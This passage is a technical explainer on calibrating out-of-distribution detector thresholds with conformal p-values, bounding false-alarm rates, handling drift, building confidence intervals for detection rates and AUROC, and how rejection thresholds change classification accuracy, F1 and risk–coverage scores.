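For 1,000 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, $(n+1)\alpha$ is 10.01, so the threshold is the tenth highest score. The more obvious cut-off, with exactly 1% of the calibration scores above it, is the eleventh highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The difference hardly matters here, but with 100 calibration inputs the same method gives about 2%.

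Very confident MSP scores are often tied. If the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold, ties push the false-alarm rate below the target instead of above it.

*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a way to hide signals in generated text, followed this kind of procedure. Its detector scored 512 groups of outputs that contained no signal, and the highest score became the threshold before the evaluation began. A new group without a signal has at most a 1/513 chance, or about 0.2%, of exceeding that threshold. The calibration data contained 16,384 outputs, but this bound depends on the number of groups because each group contributed one score.

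### Thresholds from the wrong data

Some evaluators choose the threshold on the test set to avoid collecting a separate calibration set. If they choose it to give 1% false alarms, the rate on that test set will be 1% for any detector, so reporting it tells readers nothing about the detector. The threshold is fitted to the highest scores in that sample, and new inputs may exceed it more often. Benchmarks commonly set the threshold this way at a 5% false-alarm rate, which does little harm with thousands of ID test inputs, but the error can be large at 0.1%.

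Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the test inputs is worse. Suppose a useless detector gives random scores to 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate should be equal at every threshold, but if the evaluator picks the threshold with the largest gap between them, the detection rate will be about 8 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate on average.

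Training data are also a poor source of thresholds. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared thresholds set on training data with thresholds set on held-out data in 96 settings with image, text and document data. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the average rate was 19.4% for the training-data thresholds and 10.0% for the held-out ones. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift between the training and test inputs. Overfitting would have a similar effect, since a model's features can be more regular on the inputs it was trained on.

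### Conformal p-values

The $n+1$ in the procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a statement about error rates. A p-value is the probability that an ordinary input would get a score at least as high as the one observed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out how to use such p-values for outlier detection. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

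$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The p-value is the number of calibration scores at or above the new score, plus one for the new input itself, divided by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs. If the calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, a new input that scores 0.6 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. An input that scores 0.9 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with five calibration inputs, so five are too few for any target false-alarm rate below 1/6. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration inputs, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

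Flagging every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$ gives the same flags as the five-step procedure. If a new ID input and the $n$ calibration inputs all come from the same source, the new input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when they are ranked by score. The probability that it is among the top $\ell$, and so causes a false alarm, is therefore $\ell/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any score distribution, however good or bad the detector is. As *ConfHit* (2026) states, the argument requires only that the inputs be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, and that the score function not depend on the calibration data.

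Anyone who copies the p-value formula from a paper should check that its inequality matches how outliers are scored. Bates and colleagues give outliers low scores, so they count calibration scores at or below the new one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) give outliers high scores but print the inequality for low scores. Taken literally, their formula would give the most extreme outliers p-values close to 1.

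### How far the true rate can be from the target

The guarantee that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ holds on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one, and if its highest scores happen to be unusually low, the threshold will be too low and the false-alarm rate may exceed $\alpha$.

The size of this error follows a known distribution. Replace each calibration score with the share of all possible ID inputs that would score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The true false-alarm rate is the share that belongs to the threshold, which is the $\ell$-th smallest of the $n$ numbers. For this to be close to some value $r$, $\ell-1$ of the numbers must be below $r$, one must be at $r$, and the other $n-\ell$ must be above it. The probability density is therefore proportional to

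$$r^{\ell-1}(1-r)^{n-\ell},$$

which is the Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$. Its mean is $\ell/(n+1)$. The middle 95% of the distribution gives these ranges for the true false-alarm rate:

| Calibration inputs | 1% target | 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% | too few inputs |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.17% |
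| 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Bates and colleagues put the relative error in the false-alarm rate at roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is the expected number of calibration inputs above the threshold. A target rate $\alpha$ ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many calibration inputs for the same relative precision.

Novello and colleagues tested the Beta result on real images. They divided more than 530,000 street-number images from SVHN into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set they computed the threshold for a 10% target false-alarm rate, then measured the actual rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images, enough to treat the result as the true rate. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. Under the theory, 95% of such rates fall between about 9.4% and 10.6%. This was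 an easy case, because all the images came from one collection and the target was lenient, but the theory does not depend on either condition.

### Making the target a ceiling

Operators who need reasonable certainty that the true rate does not exceed the target can choose a smaller $\ell$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, using the fifth highest score instead of the tenth gives more than 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The average rate is then only 0.5%, and the stricter threshold misses more outliers, lowering the detection rate of detector A in the earlier example from 30% to 22%. A larger calibration set recovers most of this loss. With 10,000 inputs, using the 84th highest score instead of the 100th is enough for 95% confidence.

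This guarantee applies to a single target chosen beforehand. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one needs a stricter bound. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the same kind of Beta calculation to limit a different quantity, the share of wrong answers among the images that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepts. The experiment allowed 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, so Gogulapati divided the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. With a target of 5% wrong answers and 1,000 calibration images, the best rule gave only 2.05% wrong answers on the test set. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that met the requirement. Gogulapati recommends reporting the target, the upper bound and the observed test rate separately, since readers can easily confuse them.

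Another approach is to bound the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once. The simplest such bound is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies it to a threshold from separate calibration data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.3 points, so a 1% target guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 5.3%. The Beta distribution gives a bound of about 1.6% at the same confidence. The inequality is weak here because it allows for the same error at every threshold, although errors near the top of the score range are much smaller than those in the middle.

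Bates and colleagues derived bounds that are tighter than DKW at low false-alarm rates. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of them raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005, whereas DKW raises it to about 0.04. They tested such corrections on credit card fraud, using a procedure that limits the share of wrong flags, with a target of 20%. With uncorrected p-values, 19.1% of flags were wrong on average, but 22.8% were wrong at the 90th percentile of the random splits into training and calibration data. Correcting the p-values lowered the 90th percentile to 20.2%, but the detection rate fell from 68% to 61%.

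Novello and colleagues applied the same idea to AUROC. They replaced the false-alarm rate at each point of the ROC curve with an upper bound that holds for the whole curve with 99% confidence, then recomputed the area. This lowered AUROC by roughly 1 to 2 points on the OpenOOD benchmark. For near outliers to CIFAR-100, MSP fell from 80.4% to 78.9%, energy from 80.8% to 79.4% and KNN from 80.3% to 78.8%. These drops of about 1.5 points are larger than the original gaps between the three detectors.

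That comparison is a good reason to distrust small gaps in a benchmark table, but it does not prove that the gaps are due to chance, because all the detectors score the same ID images and an unusual sample tends to help or hurt them together. The correction is also much larger on small datasets. On a hepatitis dataset in the anomaly-detection benchmark ADBench, it lowered the AUROC of isolation forest, a standard method, from 0.70 to 0.54, even at the lower confidence level of 95%.

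### Drift after calibration

All these guarantees fail if the ID inputs change. For example, if a lamp ages or a supplier sends a new variety of potato, ordinary inputs can score higher than the calibration inputs did, and the frozen threshold then flags too many of them.

When ID scores rise, the false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. If the scores follow a normal distribution and their mean rises by half a standard deviation, a 5% rate becomes 12.6%, a 1% rate becomes 3.4% and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.5%.

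The size of the shift in practice depends on how the inputs change. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested whether post-hoc detectors could tell changed ImageNet inputs from the originals. Most AUROCs were between 54% and 59% for small changes, such as a fresh collection of photographs, and around 74% to 76% for larger ones. These results are poor for detecting drift, but fairly good for an operator who wants ordinary inputs to pass. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a 1% false-alarm rate would rise to 2.3% at an AUROC of 59% and to 8.5% at an AUROC of 75%.

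As a precaution, an operator can include foreseeable changes in the calibration set, as OpenOOD v1.5 and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) did in some of their in-distribution test sets. This raises the threshold, so the detector will miss more outliers. *ConfHit* cites versions of conformal p-values for known shifts, but an operator can seldom describe future drift well enough to use them.

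Letting a detector adjust itself to incoming data can make it worse. Some detectors store the recent inputs with the highest outlier scores and compare new inputs with them. When outliers are rare and arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, so the detector stores slightly unusual ID inputs instead and then gives similar inputs higher outlier scores. Balachandran shows that in such conditions more than 90% of the stored inputs were ID, and the average AUROC fell by 16 points.

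Without labels, drift and outliers can look identical. Suppose 5% of incoming inputs are outliers, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the top 10% of ID inputs. Then 14.5% of all inputs fall in that range, made up of the 5% that are outliers and a tenth of the other 95%. Drifted ID inputs with no outliers among them could produce exactly the same scores. A rule that keeps to 10% false alarms under pure drift can flag only 10 out of every 14.5 inputs in the range. Because the rule can't distinguish the two cases, it must flag the same share when there are outliers, so it catches at most 69% of them. Balachandran's own method, which sets the threshold from recent unlabelled inputs, kept false alarms at 4.2% on average against a target of 10%, and retained a median of 67% of the detections that a correctly calibrated threshold would have made.

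The direct solution is to label a random sample of recent inputs from time to time and recalibrate on the ID ones. A rising flag rate is a good reason to do this early. Testing for drift by combining many p-values is riskier, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, gives false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. They also derive a corrected version.

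### Intervals for false-alarm and detection rates

With a frozen threshold and independent test inputs, each count of flags follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. There are two common ways to compute a 95% interval from it. The Wilson interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ inputs, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

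The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the detector flags $k$ of the $n$ inputs, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of the $\mathrm{Beta}(k, n-k+1)$ distribution, and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of the $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1, n-k)$ distribution.

The first worked example had 50 false alarms among 1,000 ID inputs and 120 detections among 200 OOD inputs. The Wilson intervals are 3.8% to 6.5% for the false-alarm rate and 53% to 67% for the detection rate. For 10 false alarms in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.54% to 1.83% and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.48% to 1.83%. Either method is suitable, but the familiar formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is not when events are rare, because it gives an interval of zero width if there are no false alarms.

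A detection rate estimated from only a few outliers is very uncertain. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* gives the example of a test set with 12 malignant tumours. Finding 11 of them is a detection rate of 91.7%, but the exact confidence interval runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

The false-alarm rate on the test set can miss the target because the calibration set and the test set are both random samples. With a 1% target and 1,000 inputs in each set, a sound procedure gives between 3 and 20 false alarms on the test set about 95% of the time. A count of 18 is therefore no reason to suspect a mistake, but 40 would suggest drift or a mix-up in the data.

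### Intervals for AUROC

The AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, and pairs that share an input are not independent. A million pairs from 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs therefore contain far less information than a million separate trials. With $m$ outliers, $n$ ID inputs and an AUROC of $A$, Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, give the variance as

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}.$$

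Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random outliers both outscore the same ID input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one outlier outscores two random ID inputs. These depend on the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, approximated them from the AUROC alone, by assuming exponential distributions:

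$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.90 with 1,000 inputs of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. The standard error is then 0.007, and the 95% interval is about 0.886 to 0.914. With 9,000 inputs of each kind, as on a CIFAR benchmark, the margin shrinks to about 0.005 on either side. That margin is smaller than the correction by Novello and colleagues, mainly because that correction has to hold at every threshold at once.

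The Hanley–McNeil formula is most useful for planning a test or judging a published AUROC without the scores. For example, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung patients, used the formula to predict an interval of 0.66 to 0.84 for an expected AUROC of 0.75, with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other.

An evaluator who has the scores can use DeLong's method, which doesn't assume a distribution. It computes the share of ID inputs that each outlier outscores, and the share of outliers that outscore each ID input. If $S_\text{OOD}$ and $S_\text{ID}$ are the sample variances of these two sets of shares, the variance of the AUROC is

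$$\frac{S_\text{OOD}}{m} + \frac{S_\text{ID}}{n}.$$

In the hand-drawn example with four outliers and five ID inputs, the outliers' shares are 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the ID inputs' shares are 1, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The variance is 0.037/4 + 0.05/5 = 0.019, so the standard error is 0.14. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.85 runs from 0.58 to 1.12, even though the true value cannot exceed 1.

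A remedy is to compute the interval for $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$ and convert it back, which gives 0.40 to 0.98. In simulations by Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014, *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*) with 40 inputs in total and a true AUROC of 0.9, an untransformed interval of this kind contained the true value only 89% of the time. The transformed version contained it close to 95% of the time in most conditions. They also tried treating the AUROC as an ordinary proportion, with the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson formula, but the intervals were too narrow for some AUROCs and too wide for others, so those formulas should be used only for rates.

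The bootstrap is slower but works for any measure. It resamples the test inputs with replacement, separately for ID and OOD inputs, recomputes the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) use DeLong's method for the full area in *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, and the bootstrap for partial areas and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. They find that 2,000 repetitions are enough for a stable first significant digit and 10,000 for a stable second. The bootstrap is unreliable at the extreme edge of the curve, because resampling can't produce a score higher than the highest in the sample.

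Comparing two detectors on the same inputs requires a confidence interval for the difference between their AUROCs. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of this difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.007 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0044. Treating the detectors as independent would give 0.0099 and could hide a real difference. The interval applies only to the trained network that was tested, and retraining can change the result by far more than the interval allows for.

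### Intervals around the ROC curve

The confidence interval for a detection rate depends on whether the threshold or the false-alarm rate is fixed. Robin and colleagues illustrate this with a clinical score for 141 patients with brain haemorrhage. At a fixed threshold of 4.5, the intervals were 1.1% to 11.0% for the false-alarm rate and 26% to 54% for the detection rate. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, the interval for the detection rate was 33% to 69%. Anyone who reports the detection interval at a fixed threshold also has to report the false-alarm interval.

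At a fixed false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the position of the threshold is itself uncertain. If $R$ is the detection rate at that point of the curve and $R'$ is the slope there, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{R(1-R)}{m} + (R')^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}.$$

ROC curves are usually steep at the left edge, so error from setting the threshold on a finite ID sample can account for most of the variance in the detection rate. Detector A catches 30% of outliers at 1% false alarms, where its curve has a slope of about 13. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the detection rate is 8.6 points. Ten times as many outliers would reduce it only to 8.1, but ten times as many ID inputs would reduce it to 3.8. An evaluator who wants a precise detection rate at a low false-alarm rate should therefore often collect more ID inputs.

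Computing such an interval at many false-alarm rates and joining the endpoints gives a pointwise band. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true detection rate at its own false-alarm rate, but the band has a lower chance of containing the whole true curve, so a band for the whole curve has to be wider. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the DKW inequality gives a margin of error of 4.7 points in both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at every threshold, which is almost useless below 5% false alarms. Choosing two or three false-alarm rates beforehand and widening their intervals slightly is usually better. For three rates, using 98.3% intervals gives at least 95% confidence that all three contain the true detection rates.

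### How many test inputs are enough

A detector with a nonzero false-alarm rate can raise no false alarms on a finite sample. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 inputs could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

Estimating a rate takes many more inputs than showing that it is below some limit. The relative standard error of an estimated rate is

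$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}},$$

so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 false alarms. The table gives the number of ID inputs for both purposes.

| False-alarm rate | Inputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is lower (95% confidence) | Inputs to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1,000,000 |

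OpenOOD's 9,000 ID test images for CIFAR-10 are nearly enough for a 1% false-alarm rate. A 0.1% rate corresponds to only nine false alarms, so the relative standard error is 33%.

Evaluators need more outliers if they want to report detection rates for smaller groups of them. With 1,000 outliers, a detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of 3 points. NINCO has an average of 92 images per class, so a detection rate near 50% on a single class has a margin of about 10 points. That is precise enough to show that a detector misses nearly all images of one class, such as fur seals, but not to rank detectors on a single class, such as doughnuts.

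These numbers assume independent inputs. Consecutive video frames and multiple images of the same object are not independent, so ordinary formulas give intervals that are too narrow. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* simulated repeated measurements on the same subjects. When subjects differed strongly, the usual bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 63% to 82% of the time. An evaluator with such data should resample whole subjects, videos or production days instead of single images. Calibration data can have the same problem. A food-sorting line that takes ten pictures a second can collect 100,000 clean images in under three hours, but they all come from one morning, with the same lighting and perhaps a single delivery of potatoes. Fewer images spread over several weeks would give a more trustworthy threshold.

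## How the threshold changes classification scores

When a detector filters a classifier's inputs, the classifier does not answer any ID input that the detector flags. Moving the outlier threshold therefore changes how many outliers the system catches, how many inputs it answers (its coverage) and how often its answers are right.

Suppose a test has 10,000 ID inputs, which the classifier labels with 90% accuracy, and 1,000 OOD inputs. At the chosen threshold the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 60%, so the detector flags 500 ID inputs and 600 outliers. The effect on accuracy depends on something neither rate reveals, namely how many of those 500 ID inputs the classifier would have got wrong. If the number is 300, the test gives these six counts:

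| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ID input, classifier right | 200 | 8,800 |
| ID input, classifier wrong | 300 | 700 |
| OOD input | 600 | 400 |

### Four scores from the same counts

Accuracy on accepted ID inputs is 8,800 out of 9,500. Dividing the 8,800 by all 10,000 ID inputs gives the share that get a correct answer, so a flagged ID input counts as a failure even if the flag prevented a mistake. Accuracy on all accepted inputs also includes the 400 accepted outliers, which all count as errors because none of the classifier's labels can be right for them.

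| Score | 300 of 500 false alarms were errors | Flags unrelated to errors | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on accepted ID inputs | 92.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Correct answers over all ID inputs | 88.0% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on everything accepted | 88.9% | 86.4% | 81.8% |
| Macro-F1 with "unknown" as a class | 0.856 | 0.833 | 0.779 |

If the flags are unrelated to errors, only 50 of the 500 false alarms are classifier errors, the same 10% as among all ID inputs. The detector then discards 450 correct predictions instead of 200. Its false-alarm rate, detection rate and AUROC can be the same in both cases.

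The fourth score treats the system as a classifier with one more class, "unknown", whose true members are the outliers. F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of inputs correctly assigned to the class, divided by the sum of the number assigned to it and the number that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes.

With ten equally common classes, and the errors and accepted outliers spread evenly among them, the system labels 880 inputs correctly in each class. It assigns each class label 990 times, and each class has 1,000 inputs, so the F1 for each class is 1,760/1,990, or 0.884. The system flags 1,100 inputs as "unknown", including 600 of the 1,000 outliers, so the F1 for "unknown" is 0.571. The average of the eleven F1 values is 0.856.

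Macro-F1 gives "unknown" the same weight as any other class. With ten known classes, that weight is 1/11, compared with 1/2 for detection in a score split evenly between classification and detection. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, "unknown" contributes at most 0.001 to the average, so a detector can noticeably affect the score only through the precision and recall of the known classes.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, define F1 differently, without an extra class. Their precision is the accuracy on all accepted inputs, and their recall is the number of correct answers divided by the number of ID inputs. This F1 is also 0.884 in the example, but it need not match the average over the known classes in general. Anyone who reports F1 for a system with a detector has to specify which version they used.

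The accuracy figures follow from a few rates. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, $e$ the share of false alarms that would have been wrong answers, and $r$ the number of outliers per ID input. Correct answers over all ID inputs are

$$c = a - \alpha(1-e),$$

accuracy on accepted ID inputs is $c/(1-\alpha)$, and accuracy on everything accepted is

$$\frac{c}{(1-\alpha) + r\,(1-\text{TPR})}.$$

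The first of these cannot exceed $a$, because a detector only removes answers. Accuracy on accepted ID inputs exceeds $a$ only if $e > 1-a$, meaning that errors are more common among false alarms than among ID inputs overall.

Only the last formula contains $r$. With the same classifier and detector, accuracy on everything accepted would be 92.2% if there were 100 outliers instead of 1,000, and 65.2% if there were 10,000. As with precision, an evaluator who publishes this score needs to give the share of outliers with it.

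Coverage can also be computed over ID inputs alone or over all inputs. The system in the example accepts 95% of the ID inputs and 90% of all 11,000 inputs. Li and colleagues count only ID inputs, so coverage doesn't fall just because the test contains more outliers for the detector to reject.

### Moving the threshold

Here is the same classifier at three thresholds, with plausible values for the two new ones. The threshold rises from right to left.

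| | No detector | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0% | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Classifier errors among false alarms | none | 80 of 100 | 300 of 500 | 650 of 2,000 |
| Accuracy on accepted ID inputs | 90.0% | 90.7% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Correct answers over all ID inputs | 90.0% | 89.8% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on everything accepted | 81.8% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
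| Macro-F1 | 0.779 | 0.838 | 0.856 | 0.806 |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers both accuracies on accepted inputs, because the detector accepts more mistakes and more outliers. It also raises the share of ID inputs that get a correct answer. Macro-F1 is highest at 5% and falls if the rate is raised or lowered.

This makes it easy for developers to make a system look better by choosing which scores to report. For example, a developer can raise accuracy on accepted ID inputs to 95.6% by rejecting a fifth of all ID inputs. That accuracy means little unless the developer also reports coverage.

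The table also helps in choosing a threshold. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% rejects another 180 right answers, 220 wrong answers and 250 outliers, or about 0.4 right answers for each wrong answer or outlier. Raising it from 5% to 20% rejects another 1,150 right answers, 350 wrong answers and 250 outliers, or about 1.9 for each. The 20% rate is therefore worth using only if accepting a wrong answer or an outlier does at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer. No single score in the table can settle whether it does. Macro-F1 peaks at 5%, but it doesn't take these harms into account.

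### How often false alarms are classifier errors

What a real detector's score measures mainly determines whether the detector is closer to the "300 of 500" column or the "unrelated" column. Krumpl and colleagues tested this on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture but differ in training. They split the ID test images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measured how well each detector's score separates the two groups from each other and each group from the outliers. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

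| Detector | Right against wrong answers | Correctly classified ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

MSP is good at finding the classifier's mistakes because its score is the classifier's own confidence. For the same reason, it often flags these mistakes as outliers. GRAM's score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. KNN's score is in between, but much closer to GRAM's.

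If we assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, we can use these AUROCs to estimate how many of the 500 false alarms in the 10,000-input example would be classification errors. MSP's AUROC of 84.75% would give about 290, close to the "300 of 500" column. KNN's 63.15% would give about 110, and GRAM's would give the 50 expected by chance, as in the "unrelated" column.

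The ordinary AUROC mixes the last two columns of the table. A random ID input is one that the classifier gets right with probability $a$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a\cdot\text{AUROC}_\text{correct} + (1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_\text{wrong}.$$

For a classifier with 77% accuracy, this gives about 85% for MSP, 88% for KNN and 90% for GRAM. MSP scores lowest, although it is slightly better than the other two at separating correctly classified images from outliers. It scores lower only because of ID images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. The main disagreement about these scores is whether this should count against MSP.

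### Is flagging a mistake a false alarm or a service?

Krumpl and colleagues think a good detector should do well on both groups of ID images, because that shows its score reflects a change in the data and not just the classifier's uncertainty. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund had earlier taken a similar position in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained 396 classifiers, most of them on partly wrong labels, and tested 20 detectors on each. In one set of CIFAR-10 labels from crowd workers, 40% were wrong. Most of the detectors were poor at telling misclassified ID images from outliers, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call an overlooked limitation. A detector that confuses the two gets worse as the classifier does, which matters in practice because classifiers trained on cheaply labelled data make many mistakes.

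The opposing view starts from the user's need to avoid acting on wrong answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a safety monitor should catch inputs that the model gets wrong, which are not the same as inputs from outside the training distribution. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and flagging that input only makes the system less available. It may also fail on a familiar input, and the paper calls it "counter-productive" to want a monitor to accept such an input.

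Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, turn this view into a definition. An input deserves a flag if the deployed classifier would get it wrong, and not otherwise. They call the definition model-specific because the right decision for an input depends on the classifier. It covers three kinds of test data:

- an input from a new class always deserves a flag, since every available label is wrong;
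- an ordinary ID input deserves one only if the classifier gets it wrong;
- the same goes for a known object in an unfamiliar style or condition, such as a painting of a dog or a badly blurred photograph.

The definition also determines whether flagging a blurred dog is a mistake. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Averly and Chao found that a standard ResNet-50 classifier was right on 36% of the images, and a version trained on images paired with text was right on 61%. Flagging all these images would discard many correct answers, and accepting them all would let through even more wrong ones from the standard classifier.

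In the 10,000-input example, the 1,000 outliers and the classifier's 1,000 mistakes should all be flagged under this definition. The detector catches 900 of these 2,000 inputs, or 45%. Its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.2%, because it flags only 200 of the 9,000 inputs that the classifier gets right. If the flags were unrelated to the classifier's errors, the detector would catch 32.5% and the false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

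Averly and Chao therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of correctly classified ID inputs, ignoring the misclassified ones. Misclassified inputs tend to get high outlier scores, so leaving them out allows a lower threshold. The miss rate for new classes fell for every detector they tried, most of all for MSP, which then performed about as well as more advanced methods. On the standard ResNet-50, with iNaturalist photographs as the outliers, MSP's miss rate fell from 53% to 30%.

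The new false-alarm rate leaves out flags on ID images that the classifier got wrong. The classifier was wrong on 24% of ID images, and at this threshold MSP flagged 38% of those. In total, MSP flagged about 13% of ID images, not 5%, compared with about 10% for the energy score. MSP therefore caught up partly because it was allowed to flag more images. This is a problem for users who need to keep the total number of flags low, but not for those who think the misclassified images should be flagged.

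Which view to take seems to depend mostly on what happens to a flagged input. If a person then labels it, catching a classifier error helps the user, and it makes little difference why the classifier would have failed. But a food-sorting line that discards whatever it flags would waste a good potato that the classifier would have put in the wrong size grade.

A team that searches the flagged inputs for new classes also has reason to prefer the stricter view, since it does not want difficult examples of old classes mixed in with the outliers. In the example, 600 of the 1,100 flagged inputs are outliers. The other 500 belong to old classes, and the 300 that the classifier got wrong are no more useful to this team than the 200 it got right.

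A paper can avoid choosing between the two views by publishing the six counts. It can also give the same information by splitting the false-alarm rate according to whether the classifier is right. In this example, the detector flags 2.2% of the ID inputs that the classifier gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The scores under either view can be calculated from these two rates together with the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate.

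### Risk against coverage

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on accepted inputs (risk) against the share of inputs accepted (coverage) across all thresholds. In the example, for ID inputs only, the risk is 10% at full coverage, 7.4% at 95% coverage and 4.4% at 80%.

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Computing it means sorting the inputs from least to most suspicious, then averaging the error rates among the first one, the first two, and so on. If the classifier's answers on five inputs, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.197. With both mistakes at the end, the average would be 0.13, the lowest possible with two mistakes. A random order would give 0.4 on average, the classifier's overall error rate.

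AURC depends on the classifier as well as on the detector's score, because a classifier that makes few mistakes has low risk in any order. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use a normalised version,

$$\frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_\text{best}}{\text{AURC}_\text{random} - \text{AURC}_\text{best}},$$

which is 0 for the best possible ordering and 1 for a random one. The five inputs get 0.25. Other authors report one minus this figure under the name selective prediction effectiveness (SPE), for which 1 is best and 0 is random, so a reader has to check which way the scale runs.

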